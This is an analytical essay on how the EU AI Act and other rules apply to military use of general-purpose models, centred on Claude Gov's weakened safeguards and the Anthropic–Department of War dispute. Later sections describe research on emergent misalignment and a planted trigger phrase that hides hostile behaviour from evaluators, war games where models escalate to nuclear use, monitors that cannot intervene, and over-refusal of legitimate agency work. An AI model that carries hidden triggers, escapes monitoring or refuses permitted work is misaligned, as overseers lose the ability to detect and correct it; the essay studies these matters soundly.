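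Besliu also quotes Justinas Lingevičius, a researcher at Vilnius University, who complained that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. Its articles never use the term, but the words "exclusively" and "in so far" already produce most of what the recital describes, so the gap is less serious than it sounds. Finding out that a system has changed purpose is harder. No EU institution tracks AI systems funded by the European Defence Fund after their projects end.

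### Models are not systems

*First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) observes that the Act could still affect defence despite the exclusion. The Act will probably do so mainly through general-purpose models, because it regulates them separately from AI systems.

Every provider of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also document how it built and tested the model and share information with companies that build on it, unless the model is less powerful and released openly and free of charge. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Their providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks they discover. They must also protect the model from theft and report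 serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act therefore makes the norms of testing and incident reporting legally binding at the level of the model.

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" but does not mention models. Article 2(6), on scientific research, and Article 2(8), on development before release, exclude "AI systems or AI models". Legislators presumably had a reason for leaving models out of Article 2(3). The omission also fits the Act's separation of models from systems, under which the rules for a model still apply after a company builds it into a system.

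A government could reply that the omission was an oversight, since the reasons for excluding military systems also apply to military models. It would have a stronger argument in the general clause at the start of Article 2(3), which protects national security powers and is not limited to systems. The European Commission has not resolved the point. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have no section on military use, and its published answers to common questions mention only the research exclusion for models. This is mild evidence that officials see no military exclusion for models, though they may have preferred to avoid the subject.

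There is a strong argument that the provider's duties still apply when civilians and soldiers use the same model. The duties begin when the provider first makes the model available on the EU market, and selling access to a hospital is enough. Nothing in the Act cancels them when an army also becomes a customer.

The European Commission strengthens this case by treating everything a provider makes from the same large pre-training run as one model, which avoids arguments about which changes matter. If a provider adapts its commercial model for a defence ministry, the adapted version is therefore part of a model that already carries duties, and the provider must assess systemic risks throughout the model's life. On this reading, even Claude Gov, which Anthropic sells to American agencies, would be a version of a model on the EU market if it shares its pre-training with commercial Claude.

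The consequences for armed forces would still be modest. The duties concern systemic risks "at Union level", such as serious effects on public health or security in the EU. A provider would have to consider whether someone could steal the military version and use it to attack European hospitals, but it would not have to check whether an army overseas chose its targets well, which many critics of military AI care about most.

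#### A model for one ministry

The legal treatment of a version made only for a ministry of defence depends on who makes it and how. If the original developer fine-tunes its existing model, the version is part of the same model and the developer's duties continue, as above. If the ministry modifies its own copy, the European Commission would regard it as the provider of a new model only if the change was significant, which roughly means that it used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the ministry would have to use more than 10<sup>25</sup>, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. Even then, it would become the provider only if it placed the model on the market, and a ministry that keeps a model for its own soldiers has a good argument that it has not done so.

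The hardest case is a company that trains a new model from scratch only for one ministry. According to the European Commission, copying a model onto a customer's own computers can count as placing it on the market, so the Act seems to impose duties here too. But the ministry has a better argument here than in any other case, because the Act's rules rest largely on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and a secret model with one government customer has little to do with that market. A court might well accept that the general clause on national security protects such a model. These models will probably be rare because frontier training is expensive.

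Military secrecy could prevent serious incidents from being reported even where no legal exclusion applies. Suppose a shared model malfunctions in an army's logistics software and a soldier dies. The European Commission considers an incident serious if the model's malfunction leads, even indirectly, to harms listed in the AI Act, including death. The provider would seem to have to report the incident, but if the army kept it secret, the provider would not know to do so.

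### Private companies and the national security defence

In *La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered French and Belgian laws that required telecommunications companies to keep data about their customers' communications for the authorities. Governments argued that EU law did not apply because national security was their responsibility alone. The Court held that EU law still applied when a state made private companies process the data. Only what the state did itself, without imposing such obligations on companies, fell outside EU law.

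On the same day, in *Privacy International*, the Court considered British rules under which telecommunications companies handed bulk data to intelligence agencies. It accepted that states define their own essential security interests, but held that pursuing national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The European Commission quotes this passage in its guidance on the AI Act's exclusion.

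Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) may contradict these rulings because it exempts private contractors as well as state agencies. On this view, the Court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which outranks regulations such as the AI Act, so a future judgment could narrow the exclusion.

The argument is weaker than it first appears. In the 2020 cases, governments wanted to exempt companies that EU legislation already covered. In the AI Act, the EU's own legislators chose not to cover military systems. A rule that stops governments from escaping EU law does not oblige the EU to legislate. The Court has long insisted that security exceptions be interpreted strictly, so it could still read the exclusion narrowly, but it would find it harder to strike out the words "regardless of the type of entity".

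The rulings apply more easily to the Act's duties on models. Those duties do cover the private company, and a government that wanted to exempt it would need the kind of argument about national competence that the Court rejected in 2020. The comparison is imperfect because those cases concerned companies that had to process their customers' data, whereas here a government is buying a product. But the rulings make it hard for a developer to claim that selling a model to an army exempts it from those duties when it also sells the model to the public.

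The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can still apply to military systems that the AI Act excludes, because it has its own, narrower exception. Vogiatzoglou explains that a contractor that trains a military system on personal data from an internet provider must generally still comply with EU data protection law. That law protects the people whose data the contractor uses, but it does not require anyone to test whether the model can help a user make a pathogen, and it does not apply to systems that use no personal data.

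### One model, four customers

The Act's duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act's original prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and two more followed on 2 December 2026, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* sets out.

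The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Suppose a company in Paris trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and sells access to it throughout the EU. A hospital subscribes and uses it to draft letters. The company has placed a model on the market and must meet all the model duties, including those for systemic risk. The hospital's use is not high-risk.

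That would change if the hospital used the model to decide which emergency patients to treat first. A company that sold a tool for this purpose would be the provider of a high-risk system. If the hospital itself turned a general chatbot into such a tool, it could take on the provider's duties. The Paris company might not avoid those duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service. If it markets a chatbot as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission's draft guidelines would count high-risk uses among the chatbot's intended purposes.

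A police force buys a tool built on the same model to judge the reliability of evidence. This is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the tool's provider must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and the police will have duties as deployer. Some police uses are already illegal, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a personality profile. If an intelligence agency also uses the evidence tool for its own work, the provider's duties stay the same and the agency has none.

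If an army subscribes to a company's general assistant to plan supply convoys, the Act does not apply to that use, so the army has no duties as deployer. The company keeps its duties for the model, and for the assistant too, because it sells the same assistant to civilians. If the army lends the assistant to a relief agency after a flood, that use comes under the Act.

A defence contractor uses the model to build a surveillance program that identifies suspicious people near military bases, and sells the program only to the army. The Act does not cover the program, but the Paris company still has its duties for the model inside it. The contractor must follow data protection law if, for example, it uses records from a telephone company.

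Two years later, the contractor offers its program to border guards, who want to score travellers for security risk. The contractor becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must document its training data and assess the program's conformity with the Act, though it planned for neither when designing the program. It cannot use the Act's exemption for minor preparatory tasks, because scoring individuals is profiling. The border agency could not avoid the rules by hiring a private firm to do the scoring, since they also cover systems that firms use on a public authority's behalf. If the agency borrowed the army's copy, Recital 24 would make the agency responsible for compliance.

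Small differences in how border guards use the program could change whether it counts as high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft, it would not be high-risk if it only forecast the total number of arrivals, or if the guards used it solely to rescue people at sea. It could be high-risk if they used it for both rescue and border control.

Vogiatzoglou expects some governments to be tempted to avoid these rules by calling border control a matter of national security. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a traveller poses "a security risk", so its drafters plainly regarded routine security screening as covered. The Commission also places the work of Frontex, the EU's border agency, within the Act. Scoring every traveller would not qualify for the national security exclusion, though an operation against a specific group of foreign saboteurs might.

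Until December 2027, the contractor could supply the border guards without meeting the high-risk requirements, although the prohibitions and the Paris company's model duties would already apply. The Act also gives public authorities' older high-risk systems until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### How other instruments draw the line

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. It also lets a state decline to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions. This condition matters because, as Vogiatzoglou notes, the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. A state could exempt a surveillance programme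 from the AI treaty and still have to answer for it under the older convention. The EU argument about shared models has no equivalent in the AI treaty, which covers activities in the life cycle of AI systems and has no separate set of duties for models.

The UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and limited both to the non-military domain. Neither can impose duties on developers. The panel can still assess a civilian model that armies also use, and its findings about the model's weaknesses would be useful to those armies. The International AI Safety Report likewise has no legal force. It covers general-purpose AI and organises its assessment around models' capabilities and risks rather than their buyers.

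Memorandum M-25-21, the White House budget office's April 2025 rules for federal agencies' use of AI, does not cover AI within a "national security system". US law defines that term to include classified systems and systems for intelligence work, commanding forces or operating weapons, but generally not unclassified systems for routine business such as payroll. The exclusion therefore does not cover all of the Department of War's uses of AI. The memorandum binds agencies, not the companies that develop models.

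California's Senate Bill 53 imposes duties on developers concerning "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", as Schwab and colleagues describe. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A large developer that sells its frontier model to the Department of War must still publish how it assesses whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, but its assessment of catastrophic risks need not include those from the department's lawful use of the model.

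## What happens to a model's safeguards in military use

A military version of a model can lose safeguards even if the developer's legal duties for it continue. Claude is the best-documented case, because Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War made technical details public. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes its behaviour, monitoring software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov refuses less, its monitoring software can only keep records, and its usage policy forbids fewer uses.

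Most of this description comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government offered no evidence against the account and relied on part of it in its own argument.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers use alignment training to make a model follow human values and intentions more reliably. This training changes the model's weights, so its effects remain when the weights are copied to a classified network with no connection to Anthropic. Unlike a monitor or a contract, the training doesn't need anyone to keep running or enforcing it.

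Anthropic trained Claude Gov to behave differently from its civilian models. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, quotes the company's legal complaint, which describes Claude Gov as "less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context". The complaint gives classified documents, military operations and threat analysis as examples, but these don't show how far the model will go on each subject. A model that summarises a secret report on an enemy's nerve agent may or may not also explain how to make the agent. Özden notes that it is unclear what Anthropic wrote in any statement of values for Claude Gov.

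Governments have good reasons to want fewer refusals, as was shown in 2025 when commercial Claude refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The court did not describe those prompts, but an epidemiologist may need to ask what makes a virus spread more easily, and someone planning an attack may ask the same question. If a model cannot distinguish between the two, it may be best for it to refuse both. At an agency that knows who its staff are, however, refusing greatly hinders work and does very little to prevent misuse.

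The government's lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly against Anthropic, although the company had worked promptly to fix the problem. The California court found no sign that the agency considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. The incident is a good argument for relaxing particular refusals for particular users, but not for a model that refuses as little as possible, since an epidemiologist has no more need than anyone else for help with unrelated crimes such as breaking into a bank.

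### Monitoring without the power to intervene

Commercial Claude runs alongside software that can detect harmful activity in real time and, in some cases, stop it. This software checks the conversation separately from the model, so it may catch a dangerous answer that someone has persuaded the model to give.

Claude Gov's monitor only gives each prompt a risk score and records it. It cannot block the prompt or affect the answer. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so they are useful only if someone at the department or one of its contractors reads them.

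The department can reasonably say that it needs this layer less than the public does, because its users are identifiable, many have security clearances, and they answer to a chain of command, while almost anyone can open a commercial account. But clearances protect mainly against bad intentions and do nothing about a model's mistakes. The court noted that the risk of unwanted behaviour rises when a model acts as an agent with little human supervision. If an agent on a classified network began deleting the files it was supposed to analyse, Claude Gov's monitor could not stop it.

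The developer also loses information. A company can use monitoring to learn how people misuse its model and where its training failed, and then improve the next version, but it can't learn from scores it never sees.

### A shorter list of forbidden uses

Anthropic's usage policy rules out applications for which, as the company puts it, Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". By January 2026, the policy for the department's suppliers had fewer restrictions than the public one. The supplier policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations, in which a military breaks into or disrupts an opponent's computers. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

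Anthropic may notice if a commercial customer breaks the policy, and it can close the account. It can do neither with Claude Gov, where the policy is only a contract term, as the California court noted.

Since Anthropic cannot enforce the policy by technical means, Claude Gov presumably does not refuse every request that would break it. Training a model to do so would be difficult because a request to match names against phone records looks much the same whether the people are foreign officers or American protesters, and a model on a closed network has few ways to find out which they are. Anthropic lost the department as a customer over two limits that its safeguards could not reliably enforce.

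### What the developer can do after delivery

Once Anthropic has handed a model over to the department or a main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model's weights do not change with use, and engineers cannot update it as they would ordinary software. Instead, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the department has to accept it as a replacement.

Michael, the department's negotiator, warned in his memo that Claude could "drift" and get worse as the company introduced new data. New data cannot change the weights of a deployed model, but the behaviour of the whole system can still change because a contractor can connect the same model to another database, give it different standing instructions or let it run more programs.

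The isolation that protects the military from its supplier also prevents the supplier from fixing the military's copy of a model. Suppose Anthropic discovers a way to trick both commercial Claude and Claude Gov into giving dangerous answers. It can adjust the software around commercial Claude while it works on a better model. For Claude Gov, it can only warn the department and offer a replacement, and the flawed copy stays in use until the department removes it.

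Anthropic cannot investigate accidents involving military use of its models, whereas an aircraft manufacturer would normally expect to see the flight recorder after a crash. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

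### Who tests a new version

After Anthropic runs its own safety tests, the department and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its responses with baseline model results and human responses. During these evaluations, Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests.

The department is in some ways better placed than Anthropic to do this, because it knows what its analysts ask. Some of that knowledge also reaches developers. Under the 2025 contracts that The Intercept obtained, the department can give the companies test data for military uses and briefings on its missions. The companies forecast the risks of their own future models, which Khlaaf criticises as a conflict of interest.

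Comparing a model with people is a sensible way to judge its usefulness but a worse way to judge its safety. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a standard for military AI because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. For example, an analyst and a model might each misidentify two vehicles in a hundred. Their equal error rates would be misleading if the analyst's mistakes were distant trucks at dusk and the model's included a school bus in full sunlight.

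Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model fails on a proportion *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent test prompts produce no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So evaluators who try 3,000 prompts and see no serious failure can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An agency that sends 100,000 prompts a day could still get up to about 100 serious failures each day. This estimate assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, which becomes less likely as people find new uses for the model.

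The California court pointed out that the government had offered no evidence that its testing would miss vulnerabilities introduced by Anthropic. This was a good reason to rule against the government, but it does not show that the tests are thorough. The judge also remarked that many defence IT suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their systems undetected.

Some official approvals sound like tests of a model's behaviour but concern security. Claude was authorised in June 2025 for the most sensitive categories of unclassified government cloud work, and Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the department added an OpenAI product to its tools for unclassified work after months of security testing. Such checks make it harder for an intruder to steal data, but they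 are little help in judging whether the model's analysis of that data is right.

### What OpenAI and Google have promised

OpenAI says it has kept the monitoring that Claude Gov mostly lacks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment in which the model runs only in the cloud and OpenAI operates the safety software around it. The company can update its classifiers, the programs that flag forbidden uses, and it promises not to supply a model without safety training. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part in the work. OpenAI criticises other developers for reducing their guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies, which is a largely fair description of Claude Gov.

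OpenAI argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because the model would have to run on the weapon itself. This is right for a drone that must keep flying when an enemy jams its radio, but less convincing for a system that selects targets in a data centre and sends them to the drone, so the contract's wording also matters. The contract forbids the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says that the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change of policy would not loosen the limit. But if the rules at signing allowed a weapon to operate without human control, the clause allows it too.

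Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI sees on a classified network. An amendment to its contract dated 27 February 2026 has a section called "System Oversight", but The Intercept received a copy with the whole section blacked out. Amodei, a competitor, dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo, a description that is too strong on the public evidence. A developer that can watch for misuse and update its filters has more control than one that can do neither, even though its classifiers will also struggle to tell a foreign officer's phone records from a protester's.

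The department has also tried to get OpenAI to train its models to refuse fewer requests. The request for "minimal refusal rates" that Biddle uncovered was in a contract document labelled P00003, and on 6 February 2026 both sides signed a paper agreeing to a version with that label. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation hours later. OpenAI may well be right about the final text, but the clause would still be good evidence of what the department wanted.

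Google's agreement appears to give the Pentagon more control than OpenAI's does. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own. According to Tom's Hardware, under Google's contract the military should not use the model for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance at home "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google says it remains committed to those limits. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

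An adjustment is not necessarily dangerous, and the public health agency needed one, but it matters who can refuse to make it. If the reports are accurate, Google has promised to help with changes it might consider unwise. More than 600 of its employees had urged the company not to sign the deal. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that they feared Google would be unable to monitor how the military used its AI in a classified environment.

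Less information is public about xAI. The Intercept found no section on oversight in the contract papers it received for xAI or Google. But it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so the missing section is weak evidence that the companies have no oversight.

### Whether published values cover military models

Developers also publish long documents about how their models should behave. Training based on these documents influences what a model does when nobody has written a rule, whereas a usage policy only sets rules for the customer. *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* (2026) argues that the public debate over Anthropic's contract terms missed this point, and that a military buyer should ask what values a developer has trained into the model. That is good advice, although terms of use still matter for requests whose purpose the model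 cannot judge.

Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's document is for "mainline, general-access" Claude and that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it. They do not name Claude Gov in this passage, but it is an obvious candidate. Anthropic says it will keep evaluating how to make specialised models meet the document's core objectives. The constitution also includes a few absolute rules, such as never giving significant help to someone attempting a biological attack. Anthropic's commitment to keep evaluating is weaker than applying the same absolute rules to every model, and the company could easily say which of those rules Claude Gov follows.

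Nossel concludes in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* that there are two Claudes, one with firm ethical constraints and another that will do almost anything the Pentagon asks, provided it can do it well. Nossel's criticism of the constitution's scope is justified, but the description of the second Claude overstates the evidence. A model that refuses less often can still refuse some things, and Anthropic insisted on two limits despite serious consequences for the company.

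OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, had a broader stated scope. A 2025 version applied its most basic principles, including that nobody should use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance, to all deployments, so a military version had no general exemption from them. It reserved some further commitments for consumer products such as ChatGPT. But the principles only state what OpenAI intends, and outsiders cannot test the classified model to see whether it follows them.

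### Language models in simulated crises

Anthropic says that US security agencies have used Claude for operational planning, simulation and intelligence analysis. A civilian test of whether a model gives polite, accurate and harmless answers may not predict how it will advise a commander in a crisis. Researchers have studied how commercial models behave in crises by having them play governments in war games.

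An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, put each of five models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. This suggests that civilian safety training carries over to military decisions to some extent, although the models are now long out of date.

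In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. In 95 percent of them, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller kind intended for the battlefield. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, even when losing badly.

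The most useful result for testing is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a known final turn. It won three quarters of those games, but it played cautiously in games with no fixed end and lost them all. An evaluator who had tested it only without a deadline would have considered it too restrained. General safety tests can easily miss this sort of change because they seldom include the time pressure, secrecy and threats of a military crisis.

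These games are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in reality. There were only 21 games, the rules offered nuclear options at every stage, and a model may act differently in a game than in a real crisis. The models also made the decisions themselves, whereas armed forces mostly use models to advise people. Payne tested commercial models, and a version trained for military work could do better or worse.

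In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested seven commercial models on about 400 scenarios written by experts. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The models also tended to recommend less forceful action when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. Developers had considered all seven models fit for general release. Multiple-choice scenarios are a crude imitation of diplomacy, but the results show that models that pass civilian tests can still give different advice. A customer that switches from one approved supplier to another may therefore change the advice its planners receive without realising it.

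### What narrow training does to a model

Khlaaf and colleagues point out that neural networks do poorly on tasks unlike those in their training data, so commercial developers fine-tune their models on military data. Several experiments suggest that fine-tuning can affect much more than the intended task, so a customer may not be able to rely on the developer's earlier safety tests to judge the new version.

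Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known of these in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did so. A later version of the research, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported rates of up to 50 percent.

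The researchers also trained models on the same flawed code, but with the user explaining that it was for a computer security class. These models did not become hostile. The apparent reason for a behaviour seems to matter as well as the behaviour itself. This is encouraging for a model like Claude Gov, if its training presents the user as a professional with a legitimate reason to ask. A model trained simply to comply with every request might generalise differently.

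Another of their results is more worrying for military testing. The researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. The model then gave hostile answers to prompts with the phrase but seemed normal otherwise. Evaluators who did not know the phrase would have passed it. The researchers planted this trigger deliberately, and there is no evidence that anything similar has happened to a military model. Still, the result shows why good test results cannot rule out hidden behaviour.

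The damage may be easy to repair if someone finds it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI largely restored affected models' normal behaviour by fine-tuning them on a few hundred harmless examples. They also found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in the affected models and could serve as a warning sign. Checking for it requires access to the model's internals, and on a classified network the department or its contractors would have to run the check or bring in cleared staff from the developer.

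None of this research tested Claude Gov, and Betley and colleagues used training data that no sensible developer would give to a customer. Their work shows that a broad side effect is possible, but not how likely it is in a carefully built military version. Anthropic takes the possibility seriously. Askell and Carlsmith write that even quite narrow training often has "broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". They worry, for instance, that a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

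If so, a safety result for commercial Claude does not necessarily apply to Claude Gov. Anthropic's statement that both versions went through the same tests would be far more informative if the company also published where their scores differed. It could do that for questions about biological weapons, for example, without revealing anything about military operations.

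## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans for more than a year before the Department of War objected. The department then asked the company to drop both limits and excluded it from military work when it refused. The dispute is the most direct test so far of whether a developer can use a contract to hold military users to a safety norm.

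### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, which the court did not list. The company's terms for the department's suppliers already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, so it was not objecting to military work in general.

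Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, exchanged emails and draft contract wording from December 2025 until early March 2026. Their tone stayed respectful. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept Anthropic's limits.

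On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the department's negotiating position its general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Any concession to Anthropic would then have been an exception to Hegseth's own policy, and Anthropic's rivals would face the same demand.

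Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The California court later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated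 it as essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, and that no firm doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to impose this ban.

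On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, which Parloff (2026) calls unprecedented in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. The Treasury, the State Department and several other civilian agencies had already begun to stop using Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

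The negotiations initially continued after the designation. The next day, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The government's reasons

Michael had explained the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, describing a risk that grew during the negotiations. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an "approval role" in operations, and used the talks for publicity. Finally, according to the memo, during active military operations its leaders had questioned a use of Claude that their existing terms allowed.

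Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The company showed in court that it could not access a deployed model, and the government stopped relying on the claim. By late March, Michael was writing only about the risk in future versions.

The argument about future versions of Claude is much better. The department can refuse a new version, but an armed force that keeps an old model while its opponents upgrade will eventually need a replacement, and Anthropic decides how to train that replacement. It could make the next Claude worse at matching faces across surveillance cameras without telling anyone, and the department's evaluators might miss the change unless they tested for it. Nothing in the California record suggests that Anthropic planned this, and a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to offer its customer help with switching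 suppliers. Still, officials had to predict how a supplier with strong moral objections to some military uses would behave over a period of years.

At the appeals court's hearing in May, Bloomberg reported, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability and opacity are good reasons to test Claude carefully, but they apply equally to GPT, Gemini and Grok, so they cannot explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. They also support one of Anthropic's two limits, because an unpredictable model is a poor choice for a weapon that fires without human approval.

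The evidence for the "approval role" is weak. Michael later said he meant the company's alleged offer to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called in real time. If Anthropic had offered no exceptions, it would have had no role in operations, but the department would have found the limits even more restrictive. So Michael's underlying objection was to the limits themselves.

The department lost trust in Anthropic partly because of one operation. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive mission abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had expressed concern to Palantir about the use of its technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that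 the episode created "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood the episode, and Amodei told officials before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The executive may have been asking whether Claude was reliable enough for the task or whether the task was right, but the record does not show which. An officer planning the next raid could reasonably find either question worrying, but a supplier that believes its product has dangerous weaknesses ought to ask whether it is reliable enough.

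Military opinion on the dispute was divided. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists former secretaries of the armed services and retired senior officers among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the military's national security systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in the federal district court in San Francisco. The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713). Lawfare explains that a company excluded under this act can petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

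The two courts' first rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued an injunction temporarily blocking the announcements and the section 3252 designation, but she did not require the department to use Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing the department's AI purchases during a military conflict.

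On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims, rejecting only the argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September.

#### What counts as a supply chain risk

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this means covert acts such as planting malicious code. She reasoned that a supplier that openly states its terms and refuses to change them is not a saboteur, because otherwise the department could label any stubborn contractor an adversary.

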